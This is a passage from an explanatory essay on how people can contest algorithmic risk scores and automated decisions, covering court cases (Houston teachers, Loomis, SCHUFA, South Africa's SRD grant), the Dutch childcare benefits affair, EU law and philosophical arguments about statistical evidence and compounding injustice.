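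A counterfactual cannot reveal some faults. A patient whom the health-cost software ranked too low could have learned from one that higher past spending would have raised her score, but not that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because finding that out takes data on many people.

### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose which changes to test, with a limited number of attempts and help from a caseworker who knows the model and the law. A lender could no longer pick the explanation that suits it best, and applicants could use what they know about their own lives. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, could have checked whether a better result on a personality test would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his condition explained his test result and did not affect his work.

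The number of attempts is limited because answers can reveal the model or other people's data. The lender's model above has three weights, and anyone who knows its form can work them out from the exact scores of three suitably chosen records. If the lender answers only "yes" or "no", working them out takes many more questions. But a strict limit also makes the person affected more likely to miss the question that matters.

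The proposal is promising for people who already suspect a specific error. But Huang and Grote report no trial of it, so it is unclear how many people would find a real error or how much the caseworkers would cost. They also assume that the decision is fully automated. When a loan officer makes the final decision, an applicant who shows that her risk score should have been lower still doesn't know whether the officer would have approved her.

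### Houston's teachers

American courts have considered what the government must let people check when it uses a company's secret formula. Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. These "value-added" scores are estimates of a teacher's past effect, not forecasts. The software company SAS calculated them and kept the details secret, even from the district. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

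The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district admitted that it didn't audit the scores, that mistakes could occur, and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert couldn't either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would. The district also refused to correct individual scores promptly. It said a new analysis would be expensive and could change every other teacher's score.

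The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court ruled that this denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Smith found that the teachers likewise had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and refused to dismiss this claim before trial. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy that relies on it, and he did not order SAS to reveal its secrets.

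Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure of teaching. The constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and the teachers' own expert had agreed that the scores were related to how much students learned. The ruling therefore gave teachers some protection against a miscalculated score, but very little against a correctly calculated score that measured teaching badly.

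The two sides settled in October 2017, before the case went to trial. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

A year before the Houston ruling, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted the use of a secret formula, COMPAS, in sentencing in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The sentencing judge mentioned these ratings when he ruled out probation, and gave Loomis six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

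Loomis could check the 21 answers about his past in the COMPAS report, such as that police had arrested him 12 times, but not how the formula weighted them. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS took account of his sex.

The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could correct the answers and offer other evidence about his risk, and it accepted the judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. But it ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Reports that include a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that no study has validated it for Wisconsin, and that some studies have raised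 questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

These rules did little to help Loomis check his score. If he had shown that police arrested him 10 times, not 12, he still could not have found out whether the correction mattered. With Huang and Grote's method, he could have found out without seeing the formula. The warnings may not help much either, since clinicians still followed wrong advice on chest X-rays despite a similar warning.

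Once a judge has seen a score, no one can verify what he would have decided without it, either. Judges could record a provisional sentence before they see the score, much as the child welfare teams in Colorado were supposed to form a first view before seeing theirs.

The two rulings differ mainly on how much the scores influenced the decisions. The Wisconsin court concluded that the sentencing judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight". In Houston, the district had set a target for removing teachers who scored badly, so Smith did not believe that hearing officers would feel free to ignore the scores.

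### Credit scores in European law

If a decision that seriously affects someone in the European Union is based solely on automated processing, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives them the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

This rule was hard to apply to credit scoring because one company calculates the score and another turns the customer away. In the SCHUFA case, a person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but would not disclose the factors or their weights, arguing that its clients made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so an agency can no longer avoid the rule's duties just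 because someone else sends the refusal.

In February 2025, the court explained what people are entitled to know, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated assessment. She could not find out how the agency had reached this result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good.

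According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company's explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used. Sending her a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how much the result would have changed with different data, might be enough.

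If a company chooses that explanation itself, the customer may learn nothing about the error in her case. The GDPR partly makes up for this by giving people separate rights to see their data and have mistakes corrected. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming the information includes a trade secret must give it to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The authority or court can then examine the method even if the customer never sees it, an independent review that neither Loomis nor Houston's teachers obtained.

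### What the EU AI Act adds

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't cover cases where an official genuinely weighs the score against other evidence. But Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision with serious effects on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, even if a human makes the decision. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment, deciding who gets public benefits and estimating whether someone will reoffend. Companies that build such systems must also meet standards for data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

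Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, a bank or welfare office does not have to meet them yet. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also delayed, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules but covers only systems that those rules classify as high-risk. People therefore cannot safely rely on it before December 2027.

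Some of the Act's bans already apply. Since February 2025, for example, it has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. But the GDPR is still the more useful law for most people who want to contest a score.

### South Africa's relief grant

Automated vetting, which applies a rule to existing records without estimating an unknown outcome, can create the same problems as prediction. South Africa pays a Social Relief of Distress grant of 370 rand a month to about 8 million people with little or no income. Each month, an automated system checks applicants' bank accounts and several government databases. It refuses anyone who received more than 624 rand or who appears in a database that suggests other income.

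Applicants could not effectively challenge what the system inferred from those records. If a woman's brother sent her 700 rand to buy medicine for their mother, the bank check would count it as her income. The databases were also often out of date. The organisations challenging the system cited a 2021 estimate suggesting that about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people were wrongly refused because of old employment data. Applicants could appeal, but the rules barred them from submitting new evidence.

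In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa declared the database and bank checks unconstitutional. It ruled that only regular payments count as income, that people must be able to apply in person, and that they may use new evidence in an appeal. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

The government is challenging the ruling. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury on SRD Grant* (2026), by the journalist Marecia Damons, describes the hearing at the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. The state's lawyer accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected. He warned that replacing automation with human review for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". The court had not ruled by 25 November,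 according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

The state has reason to worry about scale, but it could let a computer make the first check and have staff look only at disputed payments. Appeals would then have to catch the computer's mistakes. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations challenging the system told the court that 99% of appeals fail. Even if that is true, many of the refusals could still be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 people appeal and the system had refused 300 of them by mistake. An appeal that runs the same check on the same data will reject nearly all of the 300 again.

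The number of people automation excluded is less clear. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, links the fall in successful applications to the digital process. According to the judgment, approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. But the government also cut the income limit from 595 to 350 rand that April, so some people approved in March no longer qualified.

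### The Dutch parents whom officials did not believe

Complaints can reveal that a system is failing even when no single complaint proves it. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which later shaped Amsterdam's plans for Smart Check, the tax authority stopped families' benefits and demanded large repayments, often because of small errors in their paperwork. From 2013 it also used a model to select applications for extra checks, and the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials who reviewed a high-scoring application were not told why it scored high, so they could not have told the parents.

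Parents complained for years. In 2017 the National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of more than 200 families who had used the same childminding agency, criticised the tax authority and recommended compensation. One of the authority's own legal advisers warned that year that it had acted wrongly, but it did not compensate the families at that point. For years, the courts also upheld its practice of reclaiming a whole year's benefit over a minor shortfall, until the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

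The model was only part of the problem. Investigators had targeted the childminding agency's clients because they suspected the agency of fraud, and officials and judges applied the repayment rules. The parents' complaints contained evidence missing from the authority's data, such as which forms they had sent and which payments they had made. Many similar complaints about one agency should have prompted officials to look for a common cause.

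The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong, because many people never complain, some because they don't know their rights. A better method is to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones, and let the people concerned supply evidence.

### When a score makes a person less believable

Officials gave the parents' accounts little weight because they already saw the parents as suspects. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than she deserves. It is one form of epistemic injustice, which means wronging a person in her capacity as someone who knows things. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado applied the idea to data science in 2022. They hold that a person can suffer epistemic injustice even if she loses nothing else.

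Giorgia Pozzi made a similar argument in 2023 about scores that estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. When the woman whom NarxCare flagged because of her pets' prescriptions went to hospital in severe pain, staff refused her opioids, and her gynaecologist later stopped treating her. She knew why she needed the drugs and could have explained the prescriptions, but the doctors relied on the score. Pozzi argues that such systems gain unwarranted authority because doctors let the score define who is a risky patient and patients have little chance to dispute it.

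A doctor who takes an opioid score into account may be responding to evidence, since some patients do misuse opioids and have a reason to lie about it. But that justifies using the score only if the doctor gives it no more weight than its accuracy supports. If an opioid score had the same error rates and base rate as the lender's model, a doctor who disbelieved every flagged patient would be wrong about most of them. Even an accurate score doesn't justify refusing to listen, because the patient may know about a mistake in her record.

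Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a way to measure such wrongs. They define a deficit as the gap between an ideal condition I* and the actual condition I:

Δ = |I* − I|.

For testimonial injustice, I* is how reliable a speaker is and I is how much credibility others give her. If 90% of a patient's statements are true and her doctor treats them as 60% likely to be true, the deficit is 0.3. Quaresmini and colleagues describe 12 forms of epistemic injustice this way and use inequality measures from economics to track how the deficits are spread across people and groups. They demonstrate the method on a simulation of how a recommender system affects people's opinions.

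The proposal identifies a harm that error rates don't measure, but the formula is hard to apply to a real patient. Nobody knows what share of her statements is true, and doctors rarely put a number on how far they believe her. The formula also gives the same result, 0.3, for a patient whom the doctor believes too readily. On Fricker's account, the gap is an injustice because prejudice causes it, and the formula can't show that cause. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only some aspects of epistemic injustice and leave open what makes it wrong.

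As a simpler measure, a welfare office could compare how often staff first rejected complaints from different groups when those complaints later proved justified. If staff had rejected 60 of 100 justified complaints from migrants and 30 of 100 from other people, the office would have good reason to suspect that staff believed migrants too little. The comparison would leave out people who never complained because they expected nobody to believe them, a harm that Quaresmini and colleagues list separately as "testimonial smothering".

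## Moral objections to predictions that pass every test

Suppose a parole board has a risk score that is accurate, calibrated in every group anyone has thought to check, and stable when developers retrain the model. Outside auditors have examined it, and prisoners can correct mistakes in their records. Of every 100 prisoners with a score of 0.4, 40 would commit a serious crime within two years if released. The board keeps all 100 in prison, including the 60 who would not. Philosophers and legal scholars have suggested several grounds on which those 60 could complain, even though the score is not wrong.

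### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

A prisoner might object that the board is judging him by what other people did. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a similar puzzle that lawyers have long argued about. A thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten of them bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was there, and these figures are their only evidence. The probability that he gatecrashed is 99%, yet most people think a court should not find against him. They would accept a video of him climbing the fence, even if such videos were misleading 1% of the time.

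Thomson (1986) argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* that the figures have no causal connection with what John did. In her own example, a cab forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and six of the ten cabs in town belong to Red Cab. That share neither helped to cause the accident nor resulted from it. A witness's report of a red cab would be causally connected, because the cab's colour would explain the report, and so would a drunken party that Red Cab had held for its drivers that evening, because it would help explain the accident. Thomson thinks a jury with no evidence of this kind would be right only by luck, and that it is unjust to hold someone liable on that basis.

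A common reply is that all evidence is partly statistical, since we believe witnesses only because people in their position are usually right. Thomson can accept this, because the witness's report is still evidence about this particular cab, even if statistics determine how confident we should be that the cab's colour caused the report. She even counts some statistics as individual evidence. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, the firm may intend to discriminate, which would explain why it rejected a particular applicant.

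Thomson's demand for a causal link between the evidence and the fact rules out fewer risk scores than one might expect. A borrower's heavy debts could cause a default, so they are evidence about that borrower. Thomson also accepts evidence that shares a cause with the fact, so even a cheap phone might qualify if poverty explains both the phone and the default. But she also wants the evidence to guarantee the conclusion, and a risk score of 0.4 doesn't guarantee that a borrower will default.

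Enoch and colleagues explain the puzzle with a condition called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If John had bought a ticket, the attendance figures would have been almost the same and the court would still have found against him, but there would probably have been no video. Sensitivity also explains why someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket doesn't know she has lost until she reads the result in the newspaper, even if the chance of a misprint is also one in a million.

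They then argue that courts should not care about sensitivity for its own sake. Given a choice between a criminal justice system that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that is less strict about sensitivity but convicts fewer innocent people, they would want their children to live under the second, and it is hard to disagree. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers safety, the condition Vandenburgh applied to diagnostic models, but Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, doubt its value here too.

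What should concern courts, in their view, is incentives. Suppose the fine for gatecrashing is 500. If the court fines everyone who attended, John pays whether or not he buys a ticket, so the fine gives him no reason to buy one. If the court relies on a camera that catches 90% of gatecrashers and wrongly identifies 10% of ticket holders, gatecrashing raises his expected fine from 50 to 450. (These numbers are invented.)

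This argument also applies to risk scores. A score gives a prisoner a reason to behave well only if it depends partly on his conduct in prison, rather than just on his age and his record before prison. But leaving out facts he can't change may make the score less accurate, and the extra mistakes would harm other people.

The purpose of the decision also matters. Enoch and colleagues note that relying on statistics to allocate resources or take precautions may not seem suspicious. Setting aside the question of which reference class to use, few people object when a hospital offers cancer screening to everyone over 50. Detaining someone for a crime he has not committed is much harder to defend. There may be no individual evidence of a future crime unless, for example, he has announced a plan. Requiring such evidence would therefore rule out most preventive detention, regardless of how the board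 estimated the risk.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at his club in Washington, where most of the other Black men present were staff. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. The philosopher Rima Basu argues that people can wrong each other by what they believe, even when statistics seem to support the belief. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger makes a narrower argument about accepting a racial generalisation, or treating it as settled when deciding what to do. She argues that this disregards the risk of mistakes that the same people suffer again and again. Both philosophers take the idea that the stakes affect what a person may believe and extend it to moral stakes.

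The obvious reply is that this confuses belief with action. The woman gave Franklin an order, and if she had kept her guess to herself, he would have had much less to complain about. Enoch and colleagues also separate the two. A deli's bad record can justify avoiding its sandwiches, but whether it justifies believing that today's are bad is a separate question. Similarly, the parole board can act on a 40% risk without believing that the prisoner will reoffend. He stays in prison whether or not the board believes it, so his main complaint must be about the decision.

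The reply successfully defends the score, because a computer program has no beliefs about anyone, but it is less successful in defending the people who read the score. Enoch and colleagues mention the philosopher Mark Schroeder's suggestion that statistical evidence can support a degree of confidence but not an outright belief. If he is right, a board member who reads 0.4 and concludes "this man is dangerous" has gone beyond the evidence, and may treat the man worse than the score justifies. A label such as "high risk" encourages this mistake. Telling the board that 40 of 100 people with this score reoffended, and 60 did not, would at least make the uncertainty hard to miss.

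Blame may also require more than a probability. Health officials can quarantine someone who might be infectious without blaming her for anything. A parole board would find it hard to convince people that it detains prisoners without blaming them, because it holds them in the same prison where they serve their punishment.

### Accurate predictions and past injustice

A prediction can also be accurate because someone suffered an injustice. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data reflect. If sexist managers underrate women, the women's performance reviews are inaccurate, and better measurement would help. But pupils at a school the state underfunds may really have fewer skills, and a more accurate test would only confirm this.

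Hellman's main example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Amy is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so an insurer that sets accurate prices will charge her more for life insurance. Hellman says the insurer compounds the injustice because it takes the abuse as a reason for its decision and makes the harm worse. An employer that rejects Aliyah for lacking skills her underfunded school never taught her is acting on an immediate effect of an injustice, which Hellman thinks is enough to compound it.

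She considers this a reason against the decision, but one that other reasons can outweigh. She believes it is strong enough that the insurer should not charge Amy more. In hiring, it might help only candidates who are slightly less qualified than their rivals.

Using different data may not solve the problem. A lender might stop using income because discrimination has lowered Black applicants' pay, and use credit history, health and marital status instead. But discrimination can affect all of these too. Hellman accepts that machine learning could find predictors less affected by injustice if developers deliberately search for them.

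The insurer didn't abuse Amy, so it may reasonably ask why it should pay. But the cost to each customer can be small if enough people share it. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and accurate pricing would charge the 200 abuse victims among them an extra $300 a year. Charging everyone the same would raise the other customers' premiums by $6 a year. If just one insurer did this, its customers could leave for a cheaper rival. Hellman therefore suggests a law that binds all insurers, and cites an article reporting that 42 American states had banned at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

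Responsibility is easier to assign when the state makes the prediction. The state that underfunded Aliyah's school owes her more than an employer does. If that state later denies a man parole because of the effects of bad schooling, it uses against him a disadvantage it helped create. But releasing a dangerous prisoner would make his future victims suffer for the state's failure. The state could better make amends by paying for the education, treatment and supervision that would make it safer to release him.

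Eidelson (2021) gives the best reply to Hellman in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*. He shares her concern about accurate predictions but doubts that a past wrong gives its victim a special claim. He imagines a state that gives prisoners a personality test to measure how prone they are to violence. Childhood abuse affects the results, but the trait would matter just as much if it had another cause. Eidelson thinks the state owes an abused prisoner exactly what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. Using the abuse itself as a predictor may be different, because it can suggest that the state finds the abuse acceptable.

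Eidelson's view is more convincing when we compare two prisoners whose brain injuries make them equally prone to violence. One was beaten by his father, and the other had an accident that was nobody's fault. On Hellman's principle, only the first has a claim based on past injustice, yet it seems odd to release him and detain the other. Hellman leaves open whether it is also wrong to compound a misfortune. If it is, the injustice itself matters less than her principle suggests. Her response, which Eidelson quotes, is that their intuitions may simply differ.

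Eidelson bases his own objection on what he calls patterned inequality. When disadvantage follows race or sex, it reinforces stereotypes and concentrates hardship in communities that already have few opportunities. Choosing people by prediction tends to preserve this pattern, even when the predictions are perfect. Real predictions make the problem worse, because disadvantaged people who would do well tend to look less promising in advance than others who would do equally well.

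On this view, anyone whose decisions sustain the pattern can owe a remedy, and nobody has to establish who wronged whom. But whether a remedy is worthwhile depends on its effects. If a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the stricter criteria might have been better for the group. Eidelson's argument also gives the rejected person no complaint of her own, since it concerns the decision's effects on society.

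### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, question whether organisations should use predictions to make decisions about people at all. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college might admit the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades. The definition excludes setting a minimum test score and training a model to imitate the college's admissions officers.

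"Against Predictive Optimization" selects eight systems with serious consequences, including COMPAS, from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and looks for seven flaws in each. Better data or a better model could reduce some of these flaws, but others depend on the institution that uses the model.

| Flaw | Would better data or a better model help? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The target is not what users care about | Often | Aims that no single measure captures, such as good work |
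| New cases differ from the training data | Often | Missing outcomes for people who were refused |
| The outcome is hard to predict | Somewhat | Chance, and choices people have not yet made |
| Error rates differ between groups | Somewhat | Gaps that come from different base rates |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Somewhat | An advantage for those who know how the system works |
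| People cannot contest decisions | Only a little | The cost of explanations and appeals |
| A good prediction leads to a bad decision | Not by itself | The need to test what the decision does |

Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. However, they count evidence from similar systems and their own analysis as partial evidence, and for Velogica, a life insurance product, they have no other kind. They plausibly attribute much of the weakness of the evidence to companies' secrecy, but evidence from eight systems cannot show that every future system will have the same flaws.

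Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, so developers must justify a system before anyone uses it. Their minimum standard is that a system must deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they drop the phrase "presumptively illegitimate" and say that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". In both versions, much of the argument no longer applies to a system that meets this standard. It is still reasonable to require developers to provide the evidence, since they have the data and profit from the sale.

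The last flaw in the table can affect even a perfect prediction. A school may correctly predict that a student will leave because his family is moving to another city, but tutoring won't keep him there. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts, as in the radiotherapy example. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* warns that building this effect into a model to restore its accuracy often has morally undesirable results.

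Prediction can also make it harder for people to plan their lives. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that drops its minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers with a low predicted risk of an accident. Even if the predictions were excellent, families could not know in advance when a child would be allowed to drive. An age limit treats many careful 15-year-olds unfairly, but everyone knows what it requires, and voters can hold legislators responsible for it. When a court buys a risk score, a private company may have made the important choices about what to predict.

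Wang and colleagues ask for a stronger justification when an organisation's prediction-based decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity, when the consequences are severe, and when the person has nowhere else to go. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday needs little justification. A parole board's decisions meet all three conditions, so the board needs more than an accurate score to justify them.

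### Comparing the score with a human judge

If the board stops using its score, somebody still has to decide who goes free. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly, biased and often arbitrary. Eidelson cites evidence that algorithms predict better than judges who will fail to appear in court, partly because judges give too much weight to the current charge.

Refusing to use a better predictor therefore also harms people. If the New York bail study's highest estimate is right, 419 of every 1,000 detained defendants are in jail because the city relies on judges' predictions. Nobody can identify them, and they have no score to challenge, but they lose as much as people an algorithm wrongly flags.

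This defence works only for algorithms that are better than the alternatives. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately and as fairly as COMPAS, and a simple model with two inputs did almost as well. Amsterdam's welfare model was hardly better than the city's caseworkers.

Most of the moral objections give no reason to prefer a judge who decides without a model. A judge who thinks young men with long records usually reoffend is also relying on what other people did. An employer who reads application forms can compound the injustice of a bad school just as a model can, and Hellman says big data changes only the scale of the problem. The complaint about wrongful beliefs applies more strongly to people, since only they have beliefs. Judges' decisions can be as hard to foresee as a model's, and judges also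 have to decide what to do without knowing whether it will work.

The judge's main advantage is that a prisoner can ask him for reasons. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, argues that people often do well to follow guidance they can't explain. A child who avoids a hot stove because her parents told her to is as safe as one who understands burns, and patients rely on doctors similarly. Ferreira concludes that we should judge such guidance by its results, but grants that we can at least in principle discuss a decision with another person, while doing so with the most complex algorithms is not feasible.

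This defence of opaque guidance applies better to the patient than to the prisoner. The patient follows advice for her own benefit, but the prisoner bears a burden for other people's benefit and may need the reasons in order to answer them. However, a judge's stated reasons may not be his real ones, and nobody can rerun his decision with a corrected record to see whether the correction matters, as the board can with a score.

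A model gives identical records the same score, while a human decision may depend on who is on duty. But this consistency also means that one faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every court that uses it, whereas judges' mistakes vary more. Wang and colleagues add that human decision-makers can keep arguing about bias and values as they go, while a model applies one view of fairness everywhere until somebody changes it.

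Institutions also have options besides relying on an algorithm's score or a judge's decision. For scarce goods such as college places, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which avoids ranking people more finely than the evidence allows. For bail, they suggest helping defendants get to court. An algorithm may be better than a judge at choosing whom to detain, but a city that first paid for reminders and bus fares might have far fewer people to detain.
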